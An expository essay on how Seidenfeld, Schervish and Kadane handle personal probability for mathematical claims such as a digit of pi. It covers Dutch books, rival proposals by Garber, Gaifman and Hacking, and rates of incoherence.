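# Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane on personal probability for mathematical propositions

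## Why the standard theory forbids doubt about a digit of pi

Personal probability is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose personal probability for rain tomorrow is 0.7 would consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Statisticians and philosophers have a well-developed theory of such numbers, called Bayesian, which works well for coins, elections and medical tests but poorly for mathematics. Under this theory, a mathematical claim gets probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if nobody has worked out which it is. The theory therefore doesn't allow for a person who has no idea what the thousandth decimal of pi is.

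The American statistician L. J. Savage, who had done as much as anyone to build the theory, raised the difficulty himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage traced the problem to the theory's postulates, which imply that people should act on every logical consequence of what they know, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. He asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking or whether this would lead to paradox. He was inclined to think it would, but could not prove it.

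Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of Carnegie Mellon University addressed this problem in a 2012 paper, *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*, and returned to it in a set of conference slides, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They consider three strategies. The first loosens the rules about which claims a person must assign probabilities to, so that assigning them to a few claims no longer commits the person to a probability for every logical combination of those claims. The second replaces the mathematical quantity with a stand-in. An imaginary assistant knows that the two are equal but doesn't say so, and the person can then be unsure of the stand-in without breaking any rule. They find both strategies inadequate and propose instead to accept that doubt about mathematics breaks the rules, measure by how much, and reason in ways that reduce that amount.

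### Prices and sure losses

The rules in question come from a betting game that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti devised. In the version that Seidenfeld and colleagues use, a Bookie posts prices. A Gambler then chooses which bets to make, on which side and how large, and the Bookie has to accept. (Much of the literature gives the name "bookie" to the clever party who exploits someone else's bad prices, as the philosopher Alan Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments*. Here, as at a racetrack, the bookie is the one who posts them.)

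De Finetti's word for a posted price is *prevision*: the amount p that the Bookie calls fair for an uncertain quantity X. Since she calls it fair, she must be as willing to buy at p as to sell at p. The Gambler picks a multiplier α, and the Bookie's payoff is

α × (X − p),

while the Gambler's is the same amount with the sign reversed. A positive α means that she has bought X from him at her own price, a negative α that she has sold it. For a bet on a claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and her prevision is then her personal probability for the claim.

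A Dutch book is a finite set of bets, all at the Bookie's own prices, on which she loses whatever happens. Suppose several candidates are running for an office, and she prices "A wins" at 0.30, "B wins" at 0.40 and "A or B wins" at 0.80. The Gambler sells her the combined ticket for 0.80 and buys the two single tickets from her for 0.70, which leaves her down 0.10. If A or B wins, she collects 1 on the combined ticket and pays out 1 on the winner's single ticket. If somebody else wins, no ticket pays. She therefore loses 0.10 in every case. The Gambler needs only her prices and some arithmetic to arrange this, not an opinion about the election. Prices that allow a Dutch book are *incoherent*, and all others are *coherent*.

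De Finetti proved that a set of prices is coherent if and only if there is a single probability under which every price equals the expectation of its quantity, meaning the average of the quantity's possible values, weighted by how probable they are. For bets on claims, this means that the prices must obey the laws of probability. The election prices broke those laws, because 0.30 and 0.40 do not add up to 0.80, and this led to a loss. Prices that obey the laws are safe because if p is the expectation of X, then X − p averages out to zero, and so does any sum of multiples of such terms. A quantity that averages zero cannot be a loss of at least some fixed size in every case, so the Gambler cannot guarantee such a loss.

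### A constant has one coherent price

The standard theory defines "whatever happens" using a *measure space*, which has three parts. The first is a set of states, exactly one of which is the real one. The second is a collection of events, which are sets of states, and it is closed under "not", "and" and "or". The third is a probability, which assigns a number to each event. An uncertain quantity is a rule that assigns a value to every state, and the Bookie loses "whatever happens" if she loses in every state.

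In a space with two states, one where a coin lands heads and one where it lands tails, the event "the coin lands heads" contains one state. The event "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" contains both, because pi begins 3.141592 however the coin lands. It is the same set as "0 = 0", so the theory must give both the same probability. Adding states for the weather and the stock market does not change this, because pi does not vary with either.

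The sixth decimal of pi therefore equals 2 in every state, so its average is 2 however one weights the states. By de Finetti's theorem, the only coherent price for the digit is 2, and the only coherent price for the claim "the sixth decimal is 2" is 1.

Suppose the Bookie knows pi only as 3.14159. She vaguely remembers that the next digit is 2, and prices that claim at 0.30. The Gambler buys a ticket for 0.30 that pays 1 in every state, so he is certain to gain 0.70. If she had instead priced the digit itself at 4.5, because that is the average of the digits 0 to 9, he would have sold her a ticket paying the digit's value for 4.5. The ticket would have paid 2 in every state, so he would have been certain to gain 2.5.

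Her prices are still incoherent if she spreads her confidence evenly, with 0.10 on each of the ten possible digits. They add up to 1, and the same prices would be coherent for the roll of a fair ten-sided die. But for pi, the Gambler can buy the ticket on 2 for 0.10 and collect 1. The two cases differ only because the die has a state for each face, while the digit of pi has the same value in every state.

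The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes three versions of the axiom, which give probability 1 to the tautologies of propositional logic only, to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The weakest version permits doubt about a digit of pi, but someone who relies on it can still accept bets that are certain to lose. For example, "If b has property F, then something has property F" is not a tautology of propositional logic, yet anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. Unless the set of possible states also changes, weakening the axiom only means that some sure losses no longer count as errors.

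### Does the Gambler merely know more?

One could object that the Gambler wins because he knows the digit and the Bookie does not, and that losing to a better-informed opponent is not irrational. Suppose the Gambler peeks at a covered coin and sees that it landed heads. If the Bookie prices a bet on heads at 0.50, he can buy it and gain 0.50 from her, but nobody would call her price a mistake.

But the two cases differ, as one can see by writing down the Gambler's gain in every state in the Bookie's own model.

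| The Gambler buys | State: heads | State: tails |
|---|---|---|
| "The coin landed heads" at 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| "The sixth decimal of pi is 2" at 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

Her model of the coin includes a state in which she comes out ahead, even though it isn't the actual one, so there is no Dutch book. There is no such state for pi. Hájek's answer to the protest is that an opponent who knows the outcomes can take a person's money in the actual circumstances, but not in others that might have obtained. Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, adds that if only the actual state counted, every bet that happened to lose would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the choice that turns out best.

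So the protest is wrong about the definition, but it has some merit. The Gambler needed only the price list to exploit the election prices. To exploit the price on pi, he needs to know the digit or be lucky, because if he had sold the ticket at 0.30 instead of buying it, he would have lost 0.70 just as surely. By de Finetti's standard, a Dutch book exists if a losing set of bets exists, whether or not anyone can find it. If a "sure loss" had to be one that people could foresee with their present knowledge, then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone could give a necessary falsehood a positive probability without facing one. A post on the foundations of rational agency, *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, tries out a standard of this kind, in which the bookie is as ignorant of logic as the agent. The agent's beliefs then have to respect only the contradictions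 that a theorem prover has found so far, so 0.30 is an acceptable price until somebody does the calculation.

The book against 0.30 consists of a single bet, so it escapes the familiar objection that a person may find each of several bets fair and yet reject the package, which Hájek treats as a real weakness in arguments that combine bets. Incoherence need not cost anyone money, since people can decline to gamble, but both de Finetti and the English philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had the idea first, regarded it as a kind of inconsistency, with the lost money as its symptom. A Bookie who prices "0 = 0" at 1 and "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" at 0.30 has put two prices on one event. This describes her model correctly, but it is much less convincing as a criticism of *her*, since she would have to work out the digit to discover that the two events are the same.

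Another problem with the standard is that a reckless guesser who posts a price of 1 on "the sixth decimal is 2" is coherent by luck, while a person who reports a faint memory as 0.30 is incoherent. Pettigrew's example shows how far this is from ordinary judgment. A first-year logic student who has just learned to use truth tables meets Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), which is true whatever p and q are. Surely the student may be unsure at first and grow more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, but the theory requires certainty before the first row. Hájek acknowledges that this kind of rationality is an ideal for logically omniscient agents, not for humans. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it doesn't help Savage's bettor decide what to do.

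### The doubt spreads to ordinary chances

Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example showing that we can't avoid the problem by using the theory only for coins and dice and declining to put probabilities on mathematics.

Someone picks a point at random inside a circle of radius r, with regions of equal area equally likely to contain it. The probability that the point falls in a given region is then the region's area divided by the area of the circle, πr². A square inside the circle with its four corners on the edge has a diagonal of 2r. By Pythagoras, twice the square of its side is (2r)², or 4r², so its area is 2r². The probability that the point lands in the square is therefore 2r²/(πr²), or 2/π.

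A statistician who knows all of this, but knows pi only as 3.14159, can place pi between 3.14159 and 3.14160. Her probability, 2/π, is then between roughly 0.6366183 and 0.6366203, so she knows its first four decimals and that the fifth is either 1 or 2. Suppose she is offered a bet on the square at odds of 0.63662 to 0.36338, which means a ticket that pays 1 and costs 0.63662. The ticket is worth exactly its price if pi equals 2/0.63662, or about 3.1415915. If the sixth decimal of pi is 0, the ticket is a bargain. If it is 2 or more, the ticket is overpriced. If it is 1, she needs further decimals to decide. Because she does not know the sixth decimal, the same digit as before, she cannot say whether the bet is favourable, fair or unfavourable.

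The sum at stake is tiny, since the true value is about 0.6366198 and the ticket is overpriced by less than four parts in ten million. But it is tiny only because she knows so much of pi. Someone who knew only that pi lies between 3 and 3.2 would have a probability somewhere between 0.625 and 0.667, a range wide enough to matter in betting.

Where the point lands is a chance event, not a mathematical fact, and the theory is meant to handle such events. The point's location differs from state to state, and a price strictly between 0 and 1 is proper. But the statistician does not know her own price. Posting any number other than 2/π conflicts with her commitment to equal chances for equal areas, and she cannot write 2/π as a decimal to the accuracy the bet requires.

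### What a solution should provide

Savage's bettor needs probabilities that match their actual doubt. Someone who faintly remembers that the digit is 2 should be able to give that a probability of 0.30, and someone with no memory of it should be able to give 0.10, without having to pretend to know the digit.

A person's probabilities should also change as they calculate. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe Savage's problem as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn just by thinking or computing. The usual rule for learning doesn't allow this. It replaces the probability of a claim A, after evidence E, with the probability of "A and E" divided by the probability of E. If A starts at 1, it stays at 1 for any E, and if A starts at 0, it stays at 0. No printout of the digits of pi could change either probability, so the theory cannot represent the logic student's slow gain in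 confidence.

Savage's original complaint concerned the cost of thinking. Suppose the prize for naming the sixth decimal of pi is $10. A person with no idea of the digit has 1 chance in 10 of guessing it, so a guess is worth $1. Computing the digit first makes the prize certain, so the computation is worth doing if it costs less than $9. This reasoning depends on the probability of 1 in 10, which coherence rules out. Coherence requires a probability of 1 for the correct digit, which treats the bettor as already knowing the answer and makes the computation worth nothing.

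## Two ways to keep the probabilities coherent

A person can be coherently unsure of a digit of pi either by betting on a stand-in for the digit or by following rules that require less logic.

### Betting on a stand-in

The British statistician I. J. Good invented a character called the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data but passes on only what the Statistician has told him to, so that she can avoid learning too much. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply this idea to pi. Their Stooge picks a quantity θ that he knows equals 2/π and lets the Statistician bet on θ without telling her about the connection. As far as she can tell, θ is an ordinary unknown number.

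The quantity comes from a square inside a circle. The Stooge takes a circle of radius √2 centred on the origin, which has area 2π, and the square inside it with corners at (±1, ±1), which has area 4. He draws points at random from the circle and reports 1 for each point inside the square and 0 for each point outside it. He needs no digits of pi for this, because a point is in the square if both its coordinates lie between −1 and 1. He tells the Statistician nothing about the region except that it can be constructed with ruler and compass. To her, the reports are like tosses of a bent coin that lands heads with an unknown probability θ, the region's share of the circle's area.

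Her starting probabilities for θ, her *prior*, are uniform, so intervals of equal length between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After a large number n of reports, Bayesian updating gives her a bell-shaped distribution centred on the share of 1s, with a standard deviation of about √(θ(1 − θ)/n). In the example, the Stooge draws 10<sup>16</sup> points and a share of 0.63661977236 falls in the square. The Statistician's probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The Stooge knows, but has not told her, that pi = 2/θ. With these limits on θ, pi lies between about 3.14159202 and 3.14159296, and every number in that range has 2 as its sixth decimal. He therefore reports that her probability for "the sixth decimal of pi is 2" is at least 0.999.

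The method works, but it is absurdly expensive. With 10<sup>16</sup> draws the standard deviation is about 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup>, and the nearer limit is some 13 standard deviations away from the centre. A probability of 0.999 requires only about three, for which some 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> draws would do. A computer that draws a billion points a second would need about six days for that, and almost four months for the full 10<sup>16</sup>. (The figures are evidently an illustration and not the output of a run. The reported share matches 2/π in all eleven decimals, while a real sample of this size would usually be off in the ninth.)

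John Machin's formula of 1706 settles the digit with pencil and paper:

π = 16 × (1/5 − 1/(3·5<sup>3</sup>) + 1/(5·5<sup>5</sup>) − 1/(7·5<sup>7</sup>) + 1/(9·5<sup>9</sup>) − …) − 4 × (1/239 − …)

The six terms here give 3.14159258, and the remaining terms together change this by less than 0.0000001. Savage was worried about the effort that thinking takes, so a method that replaces six fractions with hundreds of trillions of random points would be an odd answer to him. Still, the example shows someone learning about pi in a way that looks coherent at every step.

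The principle of Total Evidence requires a person's probabilities to rest on everything they know. The Statistician complies with it only because the Stooge doesn't tell her that the region is the inscribed square. If he did, she could work out that θ is 2/π, and a uniform prior over a constant is incoherent. But the Stooge has to know that the region is the square in order to sort the points, so Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method only shifts the failure of Total Evidence to him.

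It is also hard to say whose probability the 0.999 is. The Statistician assigns probability 0.999 to a range of values of θ, but she does not know that θ has anything to do with pi. The Stooge does know, and for him the only coherent probability is 1. If she accepts his final report and asks how he got it, she ends up in his position. Savage's bettor, who has no assistant, would have to be both Statistician and Stooge from the start.

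The other objection is about the prior. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask how the Statistician is supposed to formulate what she knows about pi so that the Stooge can find a suitable stand-in for it. The uniform prior is a poor match for what she knows. If θ is below 1/2, then 2/θ is above 4, so she starts with a probability of 1/2 for something equivalent to "pi is greater than 4". She knows that pi lies between 3.14159 and 3.14160, but her prior gives the matching range of θ a probability of about two in a million.

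After 10<sup>16</sup> draws this hardly matters, because the data outweigh the prior. But Savage's bettor is deciding whether to calculate at all and has no data. The Statistician could choose a better prior, with all its weight on the range she knows to be right, including 0.30 on the part where the sixth decimal is 2. Nobody would hold such a prior about an unspecified region's share of a circle, though. Her only reason for holding it would be that the region is the square, which she isn't supposed to know.

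### Pricing fewer events

The second method keeps the constant unchanged and weakens the demands on the person. De Finetti had already weakened the demand for a price on every logical combination of events. He asked the Bookie to price only the claims that someone puts to her. Coherence then fixes the prices of some other claims, but not all of them.

*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* illustrates this with a six-sided die. The Bookie prices the event {1}, that the die lands on 1, at 1/6. She prices {3, 6} at 1/3, and {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} at 1/2 each. There are 64 events in all, since each of the six faces can be in or out of an event. To see which events now have a fixed price, let t be the probability of a 2.

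- {1, 2, 3} costs 1/2 and {1} costs 1/6, so faces 2 and 3 share 1/3, and face 3 gets 1/3 − t.
- In the same way, {1, 2, 4} gives face 4 a probability of 1/3 − t.
- {3, 6} costs 1/3, so face 6 gets t.
- The five faces so far add up to 5/6, so face 5 gets 1/6.

Any t from 0 to 1/3 is coherent. An event's price is fixed only if t cancels out, which happens when the event contains as many of the faces 2 and 6 as of the faces 3 and 4. Six combinations of these faces meet that condition (one with none of them, four with one from each pair, and one with all four). Faces 1 and 5 can each be in or out, which gives four events for each combination, so 24 events have a fixed price and 40 do not. One of the 40 is {1, 2}, the overlap of two events that the Bookie priced. Its price can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, and she need not have an opinion on it.

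This is a real relaxation, but it doesn't help with mathematics. The 2012 paper shows this with a formula H, built from the four priced events, that is true however the die lands. A formula of the same kind is "If the roll is in {3, 6} and in {1, 2, 3}, then it is in {1} or it is not in {1, 2, 4}." Only 3 is in both of the first two sets, and 3 is not in {1, 2, 4}, so the formula holds on all six faces. A ticket on it pays 1 on every roll, so the only coherent price is 1. If the Bookie hasn't worked this out and posts 0.90, the Gambler buys the ticket and is certain to gain 0.10. De Finetti's rule allows the Bookie to leave H unpriced, but any price she gives it must be 1.

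### Keeping only the form of a sentence

Doubt about H requires states in which H is false. The philosopher Daniel Garber supplies these states in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) by ignoring what certain sentences mean and keeping only how they combine.

Garber was trying to explain how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Einstein's probability for the oddity was already 1, so by the usual rule it couldn't raise his probability for the theory. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that the theory *entails* the oddity. This is a logical fact, which a logically omniscient person would already know. Garber thought it absurd for the theory of personal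 probability to treat ignorance of logic so differently from other ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

In Garber's version, a person considers only the sentences that matter to the problem. Suppose these are a theory h, some evidence e, and "h entails e". Garber treats all three as atomic sentences, ignoring their internal structure, and counts every way of making them true or false as a possible state. Coherence then requires a probability of 1 only for sentences that are true in every state, like "h or not h". "h entails e" is true in some states and false in others, so it can have any probability. Garber then restores some of the meaning of "entails" by requiring a probability of 0 for states in which h and "h entails e" are true but e is false.

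In his numerical example, e is certain and the remaining probabilities are as follows.

| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory h starts with a probability of 0.4. Discovering the entailment rules out the right-hand column, and the probability of h rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. So a person can learn a logical fact by the ordinary rule, which the standard theory cannot allow. The philosopher Colin Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), argues that neither this approach nor its later variants solve the puzzle about old evidence, which he thinks has a straightforward solution in classical Bayesian terms. If Howson is right, Garber's scheme loses its original purpose, but one could still try to use it for doubts about mathematics.

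For the die, the scheme treats the four priced events as atomic sentences, which can be true or false in 16 combinations. H is false in only one, where the roll is in {3, 6}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} but not in {1}. A Bookie who prices H at 0.90 can put the other 0.10 on that combination and count as coherent. But no roll fits it, since the first three sets have no member in common. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane therefore ask what a bet would pay in such a case. The Gambler who buys H from the Bookie still gains 0.10 on every roll, because no die can produce the combination in which the Bookie would win.

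The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection to theories that give probabilities to impossible situations. Schwarz once overlooked that a chess move of his allowed an easy checkmate. On such a theory, he gave some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. It is hard to say what that situation would be, for example whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move, and Schwarz doesn't think any answer is plausible.

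Garber has a reply, because he describes his states as *epistemically* possible, meaning that the person has not ruled them out, and they need not be ways a die could land. This seems good enough for a simple ticket, because the terms of the bet specify what it pays if H is false, even if H can't be false. It also seems good enough for Savage's bettor, whose prize depends only on naming the right digit. But it is not enough when the payoff depends on the mathematics less directly, as in the bet on a random point landing in the square. A person choosing between actions needs to know what each would bring about in each state. It is unclear whether the square fills a slightly different share of the circle in a state where the sixth decimal of pi is 7 and, if so, which step of the geometry has gone wrong. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that none of these proposals comes with a decision theory,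 and the objection seems right in cases like this one.

Garber's scheme is also too loose in some places and too strict in others. If "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on are ten atomic sentences, it is coherent to assign each a probability of 0.90, because nothing in their form prevents all ten from being true. Yet even someone who has no idea which digit is right knows that only one is. Garber could add a condition to rule this out, as he did for "entails", but he notes that each added condition takes away some freedom and brings the person closer to omniscience. The scheme is too strict in that sentences that are true by their form alone must still have a probability of 1. This doesn't help the student who is unsure about Peirce's law, and such sentences can be very hard to recognise, since a truth table for 100 atomic sentences has about 10<sup>30</sup> rows.

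### Limiting the proofs

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 to link a person's doubts to the proofs within their reach. He starts with a finite set of sentences that the person is considering. Two of these sentences count as equivalent, and must have the same probability, only if they can be proved equivalent using just the sentences in that set. He calls the resulting structure a local algebra. If a proof has to use sentences outside the set, the person may assign them different probabilities.

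This suits calculation quite well. Suppose the stock contains Machin's formula and the claim "the sixth decimal is 2", but none of the fractions and partial sums in between. A price of 0.30 for that claim is then coherent. As the person works through the sum, they add the intermediate results to the stock, and at the end the price has to be 1.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane object that people's doubts don't follow a proof system. Somebody may remember that the seventh decimal of pi is 6 but forget the sixth, although a calculation that yields the seventh would normally yield the sixth first. Gaifman could reply that the remembered digit is evidence, so the person can add it as a premise. That handles this example, but not the case of someone who has every line of a proof in front of them and hasn't yet noticed that the lines fit together. All the sentences are in the stock, so this person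 must already be certain of the conclusion. Restricting the proofs reduces the number of logical consequences a person has to recognize, but they still have to recognize all the remaining ones at once.

### Leaving the possibilities to the person

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), which directly follows Savage's paper in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science*, gives the oldest and most permissive answer. For Hacking, a state is possible for someone unless they know that it isn't, and they can know some premises without knowing what follows from them. Until the bettor has done the calculation, all ten digits are possible, and a probability of 0.10 for each is coherent. This supports the estimate that the calculation is worth up to $9. Hacking's approach also allows for someone who recalls the seventh decimal but not the sixth, because what they may doubt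 doesn't depend on a proof system.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object to Hacking's view by asking what remains of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent prices. The Bookie in the earlier example priced "A or B wins" above the sum of her prices for "A wins" and "B wins". If she hasn't noticed that the combined ticket pays exactly what the two single tickets pay together, then a state in which they pay different amounts is possible for her. Her prices are then coherent, and the standard example of a Dutch book is no longer one. Taken this far, the view allows any mistake that the person has thought too little to notice.

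But the distinction doesn't vanish altogether. Suppose the bettor knows that the sixth decimal is exactly one of the ten digits, and prices each of the ten tickets at 0.20. The Gambler sells her all ten for 2 and pays out 1, so she loses 1 whichever digit is right. She can see this without knowing the digit, so her prices are incoherent by Hacking's standard as well as de Finetti's. Pettigrew has built a fuller theory on Hacking's idea, with rules that a logically ignorant person should satisfy at any one time and an account of how their probabilities should change when they learn a logical fact. A theory of this kind can still set requirements, but we can't tell from the bets alone whether a person meets them. If the Bookie notices the sum of her election prices overnight, the same prices are coherent on Monday and incoherent on Tuesday.

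Garber considered making coherence depend on what a person knows about logic, but rejected the idea because he thought it would preserve too little of the mathematics of probability and bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory. He also considered Good's suggestion that people need not be coherent at any given moment, but only become as coherent as they can. Garber found this "intuitively not unattractive", but objected that it gives very little guidance. Suppose someone's probability is 0.4 for h and 0.3 for "h and e", and they then discover that h entails e, so the two probabilities must be equal. They can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5, and the advice to become more coherent gives no reason to choose one of these over the others.

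## Measuring incoherence and reasoning from it

Good's advice to become as coherent as one can is hard to follow without a way to measure how incoherent one is. De Finetti's test doesn't provide one, because it treats all incoherent prices alike. Seidenfeld and colleagues use rounding as an example. Rounded probabilities may no longer add up to 1, but rounding to ten decimals is surely a smaller fault than rounding to two. Their answer to Savage, which accepts incoherent prices for a digit of pi, relies on measures of how far prices depart from coherence.

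They had developed the measures for another purpose, in work on classical statistics from the late 1990s to 2003. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) applied them to the convention of testing hypotheses at a fixed error rate, usually 5%. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a statistician gets noisy or precise data. With noisy data, a statistician who follows the convention chooses a test that rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time and fails to reject a false one 81.4% of the time, over a test with rates of 7% and 76.6%. With precise data, the statistician chooses a test with rates of 5% and 8.8% over one with 3% and 13.1%. Averaged over the coin toss, the chosen tests have rates of 5% and 45.1%, while the alternatives have rates of 5% and about 44.9%. Following the convention therefore leads to a slightly worse pair of tests, and a measure of incoherence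 can express how small the fault is.

### Three rates

The size of a sure loss can't measure incoherence by itself, since the Gambler can double it by doubling every bet. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore divide it by the amount at risk. Imagine that both players must deposit the most they could lose on each bet. If the Bookie pays 0.30 for a ticket that may pay 1, she deposits 0.30 and the Gambler deposits 0.70. If she sells the ticket, the deposits are the other way round. The Gambler chooses his bets to make the ratio of sure loss to deposits as large as possible, and the choice of deposits gives three rates:

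- The *rate of loss* divides the sure loss by the Bookie's deposits.
- The *rate of profit* divides it by the Gambler's deposits.
- The *neutral rate* divides it by both players' deposits together, which come to 1 for each ticket that pays 1.

The table gives the rates for three events, exactly one of which will occur, and the tickets that achieve each rate. The Gambler sells the Bookie equal numbers of the tickets listed.

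| Prices | Rate of loss | Rate of profit | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1/3 (all three) | 1/3 (all three) | 1/6 (all three) |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 1/3 (all three) | 3/7 (first two) | 1/6 (all three) |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 | 1/3 (all three) | 2/3 (first two) | 1/5 (first two) |

Each list adds up to 1.5, so a Gambler who sells one ticket of each kind takes in 1.5, pays out 1 and gains 0.5. Both players deposit 1.5, which gives the first row. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) points out that with the second list, the Gambler can increase his gain relative to his deposit by leaving out the third ticket. He then takes in 1.3 and gains only 0.3, but he deposits just 0.7, so the ratio is 3/7. With the third list, the first two tickets bring in 1.4, so he gains 0.4 on a deposit of 0.6. Leaving out the cheap ticket now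 raises the neutral rate too, since 0.4/2 is more than 0.5/3. It never raises the rate of loss, because every ticket the Bookie buys adds the same amount to her loss as to her deposits.

The neutral rate can also be described without reference to betting, as the smallest margin within which some coherent list matches every posted price. The prices 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 become coherent if the Bookie lowers them to 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the largest of these changes is 0.2. No smaller margin would do, because the first two prices add up to 1.4 and must add up to at most 1.

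For a price on a mathematical constant, only the neutral rate is informative. If the Bookie posts a price of 0.30 for "the sixth decimal of pi is 2", her sure loss of 0.70 is also the most she could lose, so her rate of loss is 0.70/0.70, or 1. At a price of 0.99 she would lose only 0.01, but her rate of loss would still be 1. The Gambler can't lose anything, so the rate of profit has no sensible value. The neutral rate divides the loss by the size of the stake, which gives 0.70 at the first price and 0.01 at the second. For a price p on a constant c, the neutral rate is the distance between them, |c − p|.

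### Pricing something new

A person with incoherent prices may still have to price new bets. Let X be a quantity that is worth x<sub>1</sub> if the first event occurs, x<sub>2</sub> if the second occurs, and so on. If the posted prices p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>n</sub> were coherent, the price of X would have to be

μ = x<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub>.

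Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane call this sum the *pseudo-expectation* when the prices are incoherent. Their 2012 paper recommends it as a price that never raises the rate of incoherence, but this holds only under certain conditions.

Suppose the Bookie prices three events, exactly one of which will occur, at 0.2 each. The Gambler buys all three tickets for 0.6 and collects 1, so the Bookie loses 0.4. She deposits 0.8 on each ticket, or 2.4 in all, so her rate of loss is 1/6. If she then prices "the second or the third" at its pseudo-expectation, 0.4, the Gambler can buy this ticket and the one on the first event for 0.6 and again collect 1. She still loses 0.4, but she has deposited only 0.6 + 0.8, or 1.4, so her rate of loss rises to 2/7.

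The rate rises because the new ticket replaces two old ones and leaves her with less at risk. The Gambler deposits 0.6 either way, so the rate of profit stays at 2/3. The neutral rate rises from 0.4/3 to 0.4/2.

Schervish and colleagues (1999) and Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019) give the conditions the new price must meet. Let q be the sum of the posted prices, and number the events so that x<sub>1</sub> is the smallest value and x<sub>n</sub> the largest.

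| Rate | Sum of prices | Lowest safe price for X | Highest safe price for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | q < 1 | μ + (1 − q)x<sub>1</sub> | μ + (1 − q)x<sub>n</sub> |
| Loss | q < 1 | μ + (1 − q)(x<sub>1</sub> + … + x<sub>n−1</sub>)/(n − 1) | μ + (1 − q)(x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>)/(n − 1) |
| Loss | q > 1 | μ − (q − 1)x<sub>n</sub>, but at least x<sub>1</sub> | μ − (q − 1)x<sub>1</sub>, but at most x<sub>n</sub> |

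In the example, the safe range is 0.4 to 0.8 for the rate of profit and 0.6 to 0.8 for the rate of loss. The pseudo-expectation is at the lower end of the first range and below the second. Whenever the prices add up to less than 1, the pseudo-expectation is too low for the rate of loss on any ticket that covers two or more of the events but not all of them.

When the prices add up to more than 1, pricing such a ticket at its pseudo-expectation doesn't raise the rate of loss, provided the pseudo-expectation doesn't exceed 1. (With prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the pseudo-expectation of "the first or the second" is 1.3, for a ticket that can pay only 1.) But it can still raise the other rates. If the three prices are 0.5 each and the Bookie adds "the second or the third" at 1, the Gambler can sell her that ticket and the one on the first event for 1.5. He gains 0.5 and deposits only 0.5, so the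 rate of profit rises from 1/3 to 1. The neutral rate, which the proposal needs for mathematics, rises from 1/6 to 1/4, so it goes up in both examples.

This is a fault in the rule, not in the whole approach, because safe prices exist. With three prices of 0.2, any price from 0.6 to 0.8 is safe under all three rates. The Bookie gets one such price, 2/3, by rescaling her prices to add up to 1 before she sums them.

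The rule does better for conditional bets, and Seidenfeld and colleagues remark that "you don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' rule." Suppose the Bookie must price a ticket on the second event that is refunded if the first event occurs. Under Bayes' rule, she divides her price for the second event by the sum of her prices for the second and third, which gives 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Schervish and colleagues show that this price never raises the rate of profit when the prices total less than 1. The same holds for the rate of loss, and a short calculation extends it to the neutral rate.

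But when prices are incoherent, it can be unclear how to apply Bayes' rule. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe a person with probabilities of 0.4 for "A and B", 0.4 for "B without A", 0.9 for B and 0.1 for "not B". On learning B, she could divide 0.4 by the sum of the two parts, 0.8, and get 0.5 for A. If she divides by her stated probability for B instead, she gets 0.44 for A and 0.44 for "not A", which is still incoherent. Ending up coherent is not enough either, since she could do that by moving to 0.3 for A and 0.7 for "not A", which her earlier opinions give her no reason to do. De Bona and Staffel therefore judge a plan for updating by how much sure loss it adds to what the starting probabilities already allow. For a coherent person, this gives the usual rule.

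### Learning about pi without an assistant

Savage's bettor wants to become less unsure by calculating. Seidenfeld and colleagues have a convergence theorem for this. It concerns a person who starts with an incoherent prior over an unknown quantity θ and applies Bayes' formula to a series of observations as though the prior were coherent. The theorem requires that

- a finite number of parameters describe θ, and the prior gives positive weight to every possible value;
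- the *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of the observations given each value of θ, are coherent and differ from one value to another;
- the observations are independent of each other, given θ.

With probability 1, the person's probabilities then concentrate on the true value and their neutral rate goes to 0.

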